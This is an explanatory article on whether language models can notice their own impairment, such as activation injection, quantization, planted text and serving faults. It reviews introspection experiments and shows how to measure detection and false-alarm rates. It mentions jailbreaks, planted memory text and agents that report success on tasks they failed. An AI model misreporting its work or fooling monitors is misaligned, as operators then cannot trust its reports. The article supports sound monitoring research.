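# Can AI Systems Detect When Their Own Functioning Has Become Degraded?

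## Kinds of impairment and what counts as noticing one

Large language models power chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and software agents that browse, write code and send email for users. These models can go wrong while they run. A server may have a bug, someone may slip false text into a document the model reads, or a conversation may grow so long that the model stops following the user's original instructions. An *impairment* here is any change in a model's state, inputs, memory, weights or serving that makes it work worse than normal, or just differently.

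Impairments are hard to spot because the output tends to stay fluent. In *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, Dai and Fan (2026) give the example of a model running on a faulty processor, or at a coarser numerical precision than its operators intended. Its prose still reads well, and people find the problem by hand or with test suites that they run alongside the model. It would help if the model noticed the problem and reported it. Models do make statements about their own condition (*self-reports*), both when asked and unprompted, but it is much less clear what those statements depend on.

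### How a language model produces text

A model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is. The software usually excludes the least likely tokens too. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Claude models avoid nonsense by choosing only from the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999.

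Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out what happens inside. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of *layers*. In each layer an attention step gathers information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step works on whatever has now collected at the current position. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it:

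$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \text{attention} + \text{feed-forward}$$

This running vector is the *residual stream*, and the numbers the model computes along the way are called *activations*. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. Because everything enters the stream by addition, an experimenter can also add a *steering vector*, which is a direction added to the activations to push the model towards a concept or a behaviour.

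The *weights* are the stored numbers that determine how all these steps behave, and training sets them in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training on billions or trillions of examples produces a base model with broad knowledge. *Post-training* then refines it for its intended use, with chosen examples and rewards for good answers. A chat model becomes an assistant with a consistent character, its *persona*. Much of what a model says about itself comes from training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer-based language model without having inspected anything.

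During a conversation, the model's weights normally stay fixed while the text grows. The *context window* is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at once. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, suggest thinking of a fresh copy of the model that starts at every turn and reads the full history. If that copy were given the history of a different model's conversation, it would continue as if it had taken part. An agent's saved notes also return to it as text to read.

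### Six kinds of impairment

*Quantization*, listed in the table below, means storing a model's weights with fewer bits each to save memory. Operators routinely do it on purpose. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, treat it as a controlled form of damage, because the experimenter knows exactly what changed.

| Impairment | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Altered activations | The numbers inside the model during a run | Lindsey added a vector for "ocean" to a Claude model's activations. It denied detecting any injected thought, then remarked that the ocean was calm. |
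| Decline over a long context | How much text the model has to keep track of | A user asks for metric units at the start, and two hundred pages later the answers come in miles. |
| Planted or corrupted text and memory | What the model reads as its own words or as trusted notes | Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's own turn (a *prefill*), as if the model had written it. |
| Change of persona | The character that the model presents | After a long role-play, a homework tutor goes on answering in the villain's voice. |
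| Changed weights | The stored numbers that define the model | Izawa and colleagues cut the weights from 16 bits to 4. |
| Serving fault | The software and hardware that run the model | Thai characters appeared in the middle of Claude's answers to English questions, as Anthropic reported. |

The metric-units and role-play examples are invented for illustration; the other four happened.

These faults leave different traces. Planted text sits in the context window, where the model can reread it. Changed weights add nothing to the window, and they affect every computation, so the model has no unimpaired part of the conversation to compare with the present. The categories also overlap. Dai and Fan ran one model in nine number formats. The six integer formats changed its weights by a median of 0.55% to 30%, depending on the format. Two of the three floating-point formats had identical weights,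 and the third differed from them only in a handful of tiny values, so the difference among these three lay in how the hardware did the arithmetic.

### Five things people mean by noticing

Saying that a model noticed a fault can mean that the fault registered somewhere in its activations, or that the model reported the fault, identified its type, located its cause, or recovered and did the task properly. In experiments, some of these occur without the others, in nearly every combination.

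Registering an impairment is the weakest form of noticing it. Researchers test for registering with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations. Izawa and colleagues gave identical prompts to 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the same models. Before the first quantized layer, a probe did no better than chance (33.3%) at telling the versions apart, but just after that layer it was right almost every time. This is expected, because changing the weights changes the activations, and a sensitive probe will detect that. The result shows that the activations carried information about the quantization, but not whether the rest of the model used it.

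The models' own reports did not visibly distinguish the quantized versions from the 16-bit ones. The researchers asked the models whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized, and how many bits their weights had. The 8-bit versions answered much as the 16-bit ones did, and the 4-bit versions showed no consistent pattern. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) found similarly uninformative answers after altering the activations of eight models. A probe detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, but no model's yes-or-no answers beat guessing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was a partial exception. It gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that could be scored, but with less confidence when Ferrara had altered its activations, so the confidence value in its output partly reflected the alteration even though its answer did not.

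Identifying and locating can separate as well. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, disturbed the activations over one sentence of a prompt, either by setting random entries to zero or by adding random noise. At sufficient strength all eight of their models could pick the disturbed sentence out of two about 80% of the time or better, and most got it right every time. Naming the type of disturbance was harder. Without labelled examples to learn from, only two models grew more accurate as the disturbance grew stronger. (These models do far better than Ferrara's. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer across a whole sentence, where Ferrara altered one internal component at a time, and that may be much of the reason.)

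Being able to pick out a faulty sentence doesn't mean being able to find the cause. When the Thai characters appeared in August 2025, any reader could see which word was wrong. The cause was a misconfiguration on one type of server, which Anthropic rolled back eight days after introducing it. Rereading the conversation would not have revealed it. Naming a fault exactly also doesn't show how it affects performance. Dai and Fan modified two small models so that they could name their own number format, but neither model can identify which tasks it can still do reliably in that format.

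A model can sometimes recover from a problem without first noticing it. Ordinary reasoning errors are not impairments in the sense above, but they show the same separation between noticing and recovering. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four models solve maths problems and state their confidence after each step. At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence was 95% or higher. Theron then replaced the stated figure with either 10% or 95%. The models corrected more of their errors with 10%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points depending on the model. So they could correct some errors they had not flagged, once someone else raised the doubt. The same low figure on correct steps made them discard correct work.

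In the opposite case, the system recovers without reporting anything. This helps the user in the conversation but hides the fault from the engineers who could fix it. Anthropic says that its evaluations missed the August faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

### Three routes to noticing

A model can detect that something is wrong by reading what it has written, using a signal in its activations, or comparing itself with an outside record.

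Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature, a setting it cannot directly access, was high or low. At low temperature it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At high temperature it wrote of relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains, remarked on its own unconventional imagery, and answered "HIGH". These are chosen examples, and the model was not always right. They count the successes as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature causes the answer by way of the text, which the model reads. Lindsey defines *introspection* more strictly, as a self-report that depends on the internal state it describes and does not pass through the model's visible output. The stricter definition is more useful, since anyone else could read the elephant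 sentence and reach the same verdict.

Checking a model's output for signs of impairment is useful to whoever runs the system because anyone can do it without access to the model's internals. A second model or a person can repeat the check on the same text, which is also the text users receive. A model that finds strange answers in its own earlier turns may work out that someone has jailbroken it (talked it past its safeguards). In one of Lindsey's trials, the model denied that anything was wrong, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and corrected itself with "wait, that's odd".

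The drawback is that the system must first produce bad output in which the fault shows. Quantization barely shows in a model's output. Izawa and colleagues trained a probe to tell from the written answers alone which version of a model had produced them, and its accuracy stayed just under 40%, with chance at 33%. Showing the models their own answers did not consistently improve their self-reports.

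In Lindsey's bread experiment, a model uses an internal signal to judge whether it meant to say a word. The model reads an unrelated sentence and is asked what word comes to mind, and the experimenter fills in "bread" as its reply. When asked whether it meant to say that, Claude Opus 4.1 typically calls the word an accident. But if the experimenter also adds a "bread" vector to the activations over the earlier sentence, the model more often accepts the word as its own and makes up a reason for it. The visible text is the same both times, so the difference has to come from the activations. In principle, a model could use this kind of signal to notice a problem before it has written anything, whereas it can't notice a problem by reading its output until there is some output to read. The signal is unreliable, however. In a related test, the same model detected and named an added concept in only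 about 20% of trials at the best settings.

Comparison with an outside record can use server logs, reference answers, a saved copy of the original instructions, or user complaints. It can work where unaided judgement fails. After training, the models in the quantization study still could not identify the bit width of the model that produced a single text, but with texts from all three versions side by side, they picked out the 4-bit one more than 85% of the time. Outside records can also mislead. A settings file records what someone configured, which may differ from what ran. Dai and Fan, for example, mention a common Apple graphics backend that multiplies 32-bit files at half precision. And when the model itself does the comparing, it receives the record as text in its context window, where someone could have planted it.

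### The checker is also the system in doubt

When a model assesses its own answer, the same weights, working on the same text, produce both the answer and the assessment, so a fault that affects one is likely to affect the other.

A strong enough fault also disables the check that would detect it. When Lindsey weakly added a concept to a model's activations, the model usually missed it. At moderate strengths, the model sometimes named the concept. At high strengths, it stopped addressing the question and eventually wrote garbled text. The lack of a reported fault therefore doesn't distinguish a healthy model from a badly damaged one.

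Damage can also change a model's reports about itself without the model noticing the damage. The 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B answered more often that it was quantized, but this is weak evidence of awareness, because two of the other models hardly changed and the answers varied widely with the method of quantization. Izawa and colleagues attribute the shift to a general loss of ability. In the bread experiment, the interference corrupted what the model used to decide whether the word was its own.

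Dai and Fan are more hopeful, arguing that the model should be the source of truth about its own condition because an outside monitor has to infer that condition from the output, while a sensor inside the model can read the arithmetic as it runs. To show that this is possible, they built a sensor from a special token whose stored numbers round differently in each of the nine formats, an extra attention head that carries the result forward, and added neurons that learn to put it into words. On the type of processor for which they calibrated it, the smaller of their two models correctly identified its format in 99.9% of trials. On three other hardware backends, the models were right only 44% to 78% of the time and could not detect that the sensor was out of calibration, so the sensor itself still needs to be checked.

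People with *anosognosia* are unaware of their own deficit, which is roughly comparable to a model failing to notice its impairment. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes how a stroke patient with one paralysed side may insist on having made a movement that never took place. The *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* reports that some patients deny the paralysis in words while their actions show that they know of it, much as a probe can detect information that a model's self-report omits. The similarity is limited, because watching themselves on video helps some patients, while showing the quantized models their own output did not help them. A stroke also removes an awareness that the patient used to have. The undamaged 16-bit models could not reliably describe their own state either, so quantization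 did not remove any such awareness.

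## How to test whether a model notices a fault

A badly damaged model may report nothing wrong, so a test has to compare a model's answers with the fault on and with the fault off. The steps, in order, are:

1. Choose an impairment that the experimenter can switch on and off.
2. Confirm that it harms performance on ordinary tasks.
3. Mix impaired and normal trials in random order.
4. Ask about the model's condition in several wordings, including one that does not mention faults.
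5. Score the answers without knowing which trials were impaired.
6. Give the same text to an observer that has no access to the model's internals, and compare.

### Running the test

An experimenter who can switch an impairment on and off knows the right answer on every trial. Quantization and added noise can both be switched this way, and so can *concept injection*, which means adding the steering vector of a known concept to see whether the model notices. The timing of the impairment also matters. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only while the model processed a first exchange whose wording they had fixed in advance, and they removed the vector before asking about it. The model therefore had to rely on what it had stored from the first exchange, because it had no strange output of its own to read and no continuing disturbance to react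 to.

An alteration doesn't necessarily impair the model. At the injection strength that Lindsey mainly used, Claude Opus 4.1 still answered unrelated questions coherently, so a model that notices such an injection has detected interference but may be working as well as before. Running ordinary tasks with and without the alteration shows whether it makes the model perform worse. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, exclude the incoherent answers that strong injections produce from their detection rates, which makes sense for studying introspection. An operator who wants to know what share of faults the model will report should count those answers as misses.

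The normal trials should be as varied as normal use. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes an alarm that failed because its thresholds were based on too little variety. The alarm monitored a small model during training, and the researchers set its thresholds using two healthy runs and tested it on a third. It went off whichever healthy run they used for the test, even though the thresholds lay 12 to 20 standard deviations out, because healthy runs differed from each other by more than the noise within any one of them.

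If a model fails to report a fault under one wording, that is weak evidence that it can't notice the fault, because wording can decide the result. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 prompts on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. When they only asked whether someone had injected a concept, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they first showed the model a document explaining how information about its earlier states could reach it, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. A vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient worked well even without the document. But on Llama-3.3-70B, the same document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

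Users of a deployed system won't supply a helpful document, which is why one wording should leave faults out. The strictest version gives the model an ordinary task and waits to see whether it volunteers anything. Lindsey tried something in between, asking Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. The model said yes on 20% of normal trials and 42% of injected ones, but only 2 of the 50 injected trials suggested that it had recognised the injection. Under the longer prompt the same model had raised no false alarms, so each wording needs normal trials of its own. (A question about the model's condition can also change that condition, which matters most for tests of persona.)

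Scorers who know which trials were impaired may let that knowledge influence how they read doubtful answers. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), one of the two scorers was a language model whose instructions included the true status of each trial. Lederman and Mahowald gave their scoring model the injected concept, which it needed to judge whether an answer named it. They found this scorer sometimes too generous, and in one experiment they searched for the exact word instead. Lindsey has a neater solution for naming tasks, in which the scorer sees ten words, nine of them random, and picks the one closest to the answer. Tests can also avoid free text. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the probability of "yes" at a fixed point in the reply, and Fornasiere and colleagues had their models choose between two sentences.

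The last step is to check whether the model knows anything that a reader of the text does not. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues reran Comșa and Shanahan's temperature test on four GPT and Gemini models. They asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperature settings from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models that read the same sentence, and neither did better than chance. The researchers compare this kind of self-report to a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else has used on them, and says they have a fever.

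An observer can be much simpler than a language model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined a task in which a model sees sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then predicts the labels of new sentences. A simple classifier that received only the input vectors of the words, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the model or better, so success at the task does not by itself show that the model has access to its activations. If an observer like this does as well as the self-reports in a fault test, the operator can use it instead.

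The choice of examples affects this comparison. When Izawa and colleagues trained a model to recognise quantized versions from their answers, they discarded questions that all three versions had answered identically. That is reasonable for training, since no reader could tell identical answers apart, but many such questions will come up when a monitor is deployed.

### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey calls a self-report introspective only if it meets four criteria.

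*Accuracy* means the report is true. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.5 for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do.

A report is *grounded* if it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that reports an impairment on every trial is right on every impaired trial, but its reports aren't grounded. Training a model to report on itself doesn't guarantee grounding. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) warns that ordinary fine-tuning can lead to a "causal bypass", in which the state plays no part in producing the reports. One way to check for grounding, used in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), is to move an injection to a different position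 and see whether the reported position moves with it.

The *internality* criterion rules out reports based on text the model has already written. If an experimenter steers a model towards one subject, and after a few sentences the model writes that it keeps returning to that subject, the report fails.

*Metacognitive representation* is the hardest criterion to establish. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about" because of how the question is worded, and the stimulation supplies the last word. The answer is accurate and depends on an internal state, but the model never represented the fact that it was thinking about love before it said the word. Lindsey concedes that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this criterion. He asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought,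 because answering "yes" requires a step beyond just naming the concept. Singh and colleagues, whose three-way test separates injected thoughts from odd prompts, don't think this is enough. They point out that a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large could also pass.

That rule would work well as an alarm. A practical warning needs accuracy about whether there is a fault, and it needs grounding, since a warning that doesn't depend on the fault will appear just as often without it. The details can be wrong, because a model that detects an injection but names the wrong concept has still given the operator a reason to check. A warning doesn't need internality, although without it a second model reading the transcript could provide the same warning. Metacognitive representation matters only for the claim that the model introspects.

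### Controls for a bias towards "yes"

Normal trials can reveal that a model reports faults indiscriminately, but not that an impairment makes it say "yes" to any question. To check for such an impairment, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no". The rate of "yes" answers did not rise.

Lederman and Mahowald repeated this control on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 20 questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. Among the questions each model normally answered no, injection pushed "yes" above 3% on only one per model. For Qwen, that question was whether it had a special interest in fruits. They then tried control questions that more closely resembled the real one. In one, they told Qwen that they would give it hands it could feel on half the trials, and in another, that Donald Trump would inject a thought into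 a cow's mind on half the trials. Each time, they asked whether this was happening. When nothing was injected into Qwen, it always answered no to the cow question. With an injection, at a setting where it detected injections well, it answered yes 16.3% of the time to the cow question and 29% of the time to the hands question.

The researchers also showed Qwen and Llama a transcript of another model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that model. Neither had any evidence about this. With injections at many layers, they still said yes about the other model about as often as they did about themselves. At the best layers, Qwen's detection rate stayed above its "yes" rate on all of these controls, so the researchers conclude that some real detection remains. But part of the raw detection rate came from the form of the question, which the penguin question would not have revealed.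 A fault test needs at least one absurd question with the same structure as the real one.

A model may also say "yes" more often because it has become less sure of everything. Questions whose answer is always yes help test for this, because a loss of confidence should turn some of those answers into "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included eight of them alongside sixteen whose answer is always no, and injection shifted the answers to neither group by more than 0.2 percentage points. But injection evidently does affect answers that were already uncertain, since answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, compared with 39.1 for the question about injection.

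Other shortcuts depend on the type of impairment. For instance, adding noise to a sentence's activations might just make the sentence seem improbable to the model. Fornasiere and colleagues tested this explanation for their results and ruled it out.

### Prediction by another model

Comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it goes back to *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They asked models about their own hypothetical behaviour, such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be, and could check the answer by running the prompt. They fine-tuned one model on 30,000 such questions about itself, and a different model on the same number of questions about the first. If the first model had only learned patterns from the examples, the second should have predicted its behaviour equally well.

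Each model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. More training examples barely improved a model's predictions of the other. After further fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions tended to follow the new behaviour, although nobody had trained it on questions about the change.

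This ability was narrow. Before the fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. On a more practical question, predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%.

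Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise an objection to this method. A model resembles itself more closely than it resembles any other model, so it may predict itself best without any special access. They tested 21 open models, without fine-tuning, on grammar and word prediction. In both tasks, a model's preference between two sentences or words can be measured from the probabilities it assigns to them. They also asked each model in words which of the two was better, and checked whether its answers matched its own probabilities more closely than they matched the probabilities of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random start.

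After accounting for similarity between models, the researchers found no extra advantage for a model judging itself. In the grammar task, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. These results show that GPT-4o was a poor comparison for Llama. They don't overturn the earlier result, because fine-tuning may create an ability that models without it lack, and the researchers accept that larger closed models might do better.

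Both experiments used unimpaired models, so neither shows whether a model can report a fault, but they do help in choosing the observer. Because the impairment can be switched off, the observer can be the same model without the fault, reading the transcript. No other observer would be as similar to the impaired model. If the impaired model's reports are no better than this observer's guesses, they contain nothing that the operator couldn't get from the text.

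### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

The *detection rate* is the share of impaired trials in which the model reports a fault. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal trials in which it reports one.

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{reported faults}}{\text{all impaired trials}} \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{false reports}}{\text{all normal trials}}$$

Some researchers instead give the miss rate, which is one minus the detection rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that monitor other models for misbehaviour, requires both a low miss rate and a low false-alarm rate, because a model can avoid all misses by always reporting a fault, or all false alarms by never reporting one.

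Some warnings come as a graded score, such as the probability of "yes". The experimenter can set the alarm threshold anywhere on that score, and each threshold gives a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds as the probability that a randomly chosen impaired trial scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A model that answers only yes or no, with a detection rate of 20% and no false alarms, has an AUROC of 0.6, because the impaired trial scores higher in 20% of comparisons and ties in the other 80%.

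AUROC doesn't measure what share of alarms will be right, because that also depends on how common the fault is. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tests a detector for false successes, in which a software agent reports success on a task it failed. The detector flagged 10% of runs and caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms, so about 7% of runs must have been false successes. If only 1 run in 1,000 were a false success, and the detector still caught the same share of false successes and wrongly flagged the same share of other runs, about 1 flag in 75 would be right.

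### A worked example with a rare fault

Suppose a deployed model reports faults as well as Opus 4.1 reported injected concepts at the best settings, where it detected 20% of them and raised no false alarms in 100 normal trials. Suppose also that 1 session in 1,000 has a fault.

If a model raises no false alarms in 100 trials, its true false-alarm rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 100 trials is $(1-f)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about 3%, so 3% is the 95% upper bound. Lederman and Mahowald also saw no false alarms in 30 trials with Qwen and 50 with Llama, for which the same calculation gives upper bounds of about 10% and 6%.

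Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 have the fault, and the model reports 20 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, the 99,900 normal sessions produce 2,997 false reports. The chance that a report is right is therefore

$$\frac{20}{20 + 2{,}997} \approx 0.7\%$$

The model says nothing in the other 80 faulty sessions and in 96,903 normal ones. After silence, the chance of a fault is

$$\frac{80}{80 + 96{,}903} \approx 0.08\%$$

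The probability of a fault was 0.10% before anyone asked the model, so an answer that reports no fault provides almost no reassurance. A report of a fault makes one about seven times as likely, which could justify a quick automatic check, but an engineer who investigated every report would find no fault in more than 99% of cases.

The 3% is only an upper bound on the false-alarm rate, and the true rate may be far lower. The table shows how much depends on the true rate. The last column gives the number of normal trials, all without a false alarm, needed to lower the 95% upper bound to the rate in that row.

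| True false-alarm rate | False reports per 100,000 sessions | Chance that a report is right | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,997 | 0.7% | 100 |
| 1% | 999 | 2% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 17% | 3,000 |
| 0.02% | 20 | 50% | 15,000 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 95% | 300,000 |

A test with 100 normal trials can't rule out any of the rows. When the model reports no fault, the chance that there is one is about 0.08% in every row, because the model still misses 80 of the 100 faults. Only a higher detection rate would lower that chance.

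These figures treat each session separately, but a server fault affects many sessions at once. Among 100 sessions on a faulty server, about 20 would contain a report, compared with about 3 on a healthy server even at the upper bound. An operator could easily tell the two servers apart if the false alarms are independent. If a popular prompt triggers them, a healthy server may also produce a cluster of reports.

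## Detecting altered activations

The 20% detection rate in that example comes from concept injection, which can alter a model's activations without changing the text of the conversation. If the model reports the alteration within its first few words, it therefore can't have inferred it from the text.

### How an experimenter injects a concept

The experimenter first needs a vector that stands for a concept, such as bread. Lindsey asked a Claude model to tell him about bread and recorded the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 other words, including desks, honey and justice, and subtracted their average. Whatever these requests have in common cancels out, which leaves roughly the part that concerns bread:

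$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - h_{\text{average}}$$

For some examples he used a pair of prompts instead. Subtracting the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters gives a vector for "all caps".

The experimenter then adds the vector to the residual stream at the same layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + \alpha \, v_{\text{bread}}$$

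Lindsey tried injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The injection began just before the question and continued through every token of the reply.

In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the replies. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent and said yes before naming the concept or something close to it. The order requirement excludes replies in which the model writes the word first and then identifies it as out of place.

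### What the Claude models reported

Injection worked best at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, at strength 2 or 4. At these settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 20% of the time, with no false alarms. When Lindsey injected the all-caps vector, the model immediately said that it noticed an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting. He chose this example by hand, and he warns that much of the detail in such replies may be invented. The experiment can test whether the model detected something and named the right concept, but not whether the thought felt "overly intense".

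The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It did much worse with random vectors, which have no particular meaning. It detected none of these until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then only 9 in 100. This method may therefore not work well for hardware faults, since a faulty processor is unlikely to shift the activations towards a particular concept. But a vector doesn't need an obvious meaning to be detectable. Lindsey also subtracted concept vectors instead of adding them, and at strength 4 the model detected these about as often as ordinary injections. The words it then named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern.

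Most trials failed. In some, the injection was too weak or was strong enough to garble the text, but the model also missed some concepts at strengths that were enough for others. In the calm-ocean reply, the model denied the injection while visibly influenced by it, and a person reading the transcript would have detected it better than the model did. At high strengths, the concept dominated the model's replies. With "dust" injected, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and with "vegetables" it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

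Lindsey tested whether the injection only makes the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, with claiming to detect an injected thought being the easiest way to do so. He told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept it liked, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. He also tested whether the vector makes the model misread its input, since the vector comes from activations that a text produced. He injected a concept while the model processed an unrelated sentence. The model could name the concept when asked what word came to mind, and could copy the sentence word for word when asked to repeat it. All the Claude models he tested did both well above chance.

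Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best at detection. Among the others, capability didn't predict success. Some variants trained to refuse fewer requests raised many false alarms. Lindsey finished these tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't show what later Claude models can do.

### Asking without explaining the experiment

The question "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" is closer to one an operator could ask routinely. Opus 4.1 said yes to it on 20% of normal trials and 42% of injected ones, but showed signs of recognizing the injected concept in only 2 of the 50 injected trials. It described architectural spaces layered within its processing when "amphitheaters" was injected, and different textures of remembering when "memories" was injected.

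Injection doubles the rate of "yes" answers, but the answers contain almost nothing about the cause. The yes/no answers do carry some information, with an AUROC of 0.61, about the same as for a model with a 20% detection rate and no false alarms. In practice, false alarms make them far less useful than that model's answers. If 100 of 100,000 sessions have a fault, the model answers "yes" in 42 of them and in 19,980 normal sessions, so a "yes" raises the probability of a fault only from 0.1% to about 0.2%.

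Open models behave similarly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of the prompt on two of them, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B. With three versions, including Lindsey's original, the models raised no false alarms and detected injections at a moderate rate. When the prompt left out the explanation and only asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, both models raised more false alarms and detected fewer injections.

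They also varied the character the model played. Gemma detected injections best as the usual assistant. It did worse, though still without false alarms, when the chat format was missing or the roles were swapped. When the prompt was a story about an AI or a dialogue between characters called Alice and Bob, it reported injections that hadn't happened. A model's reports of its own faults may therefore be unreliable during role-play.

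### Newer models and pictures

Only Anthropic can run this test on Claude models, because it requires access to the activations. Other groups have repeated it on open models, including some that accept images. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept images, the newest from the Qwen3.5 family. Each model received a picture, usually plain grey, and had to state what it saw, whether someone had injected a thought, and what the thought was.

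The researchers scaled each injection to the size of the activation it was added to. In Gemma-3-27B, raw concept vectors grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41, so the same multiplier produces injections of very different sizes at different layers. They also asked the models, under the same injection, for the first word that came to mind. A model that names the concept just as often in response to this question may be naming it only because the vector makes that word more likely.

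| Model | Reports an injection when a concept is injected | Reports one when a random direction is injected | False reports with nothing injected | Names the exact concept when asked about thoughts | Names it when asked for any word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 0% | 1 of 151 | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 0% | 0 of 51 | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0% | 0 of 151 | 0.7% | 21.3% |
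| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 9.3% | 0 of 151 | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 2.0% | 150 of 151 | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 21.3% | 28 of 151 | 5.3% | did not follow the prompt |

Only Gemma named concepts more often when asked about injected thoughts than when asked for any word. The newer Qwen3.5 models did worse than Gemma on every measure except false alarms, so newer models aren't necessarily better at detection. Qwen3-VL-8B has the highest detection rate in the table but almost never correctly identifies the concept it has detected.

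Gemma's results depended heavily on the grey picture. When the picture instead showed an object unrelated to the injected concept, Gemma's detection rate fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and the share of trials in which it also named the concept, without claiming to see it in the picture, fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. Real photographs had a similar effect. Injecting the concept at a slightly earlier layer kept detection at 45%, but Gemma correctly reported both the object and the injected concept in only 9% of trials.

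Gemma also reported injected concepts as part of the image. With the grey picture, it did this in 22.7% of trials, and in 51% when the injection was twice as strong. When asked only to caption ordinary photographs, it included injected objects in up to 87% of captions. A user would get a wrong description with no sign that the model's activations had been altered.

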